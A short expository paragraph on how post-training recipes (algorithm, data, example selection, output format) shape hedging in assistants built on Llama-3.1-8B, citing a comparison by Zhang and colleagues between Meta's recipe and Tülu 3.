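Post-training recipes, like base models, combine several ingredients. Zhang and colleagues, who compared hedging in assistants built on Llama-3.1-8B, define a recipe as the algorithm, the data, the trainer's selection of examples and any output format that comes with them. Their comparison can help a developer choose between Meta's recipe and Tülu 3. To find out which ingredient makes an assistant hedge, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, as they would for a base.
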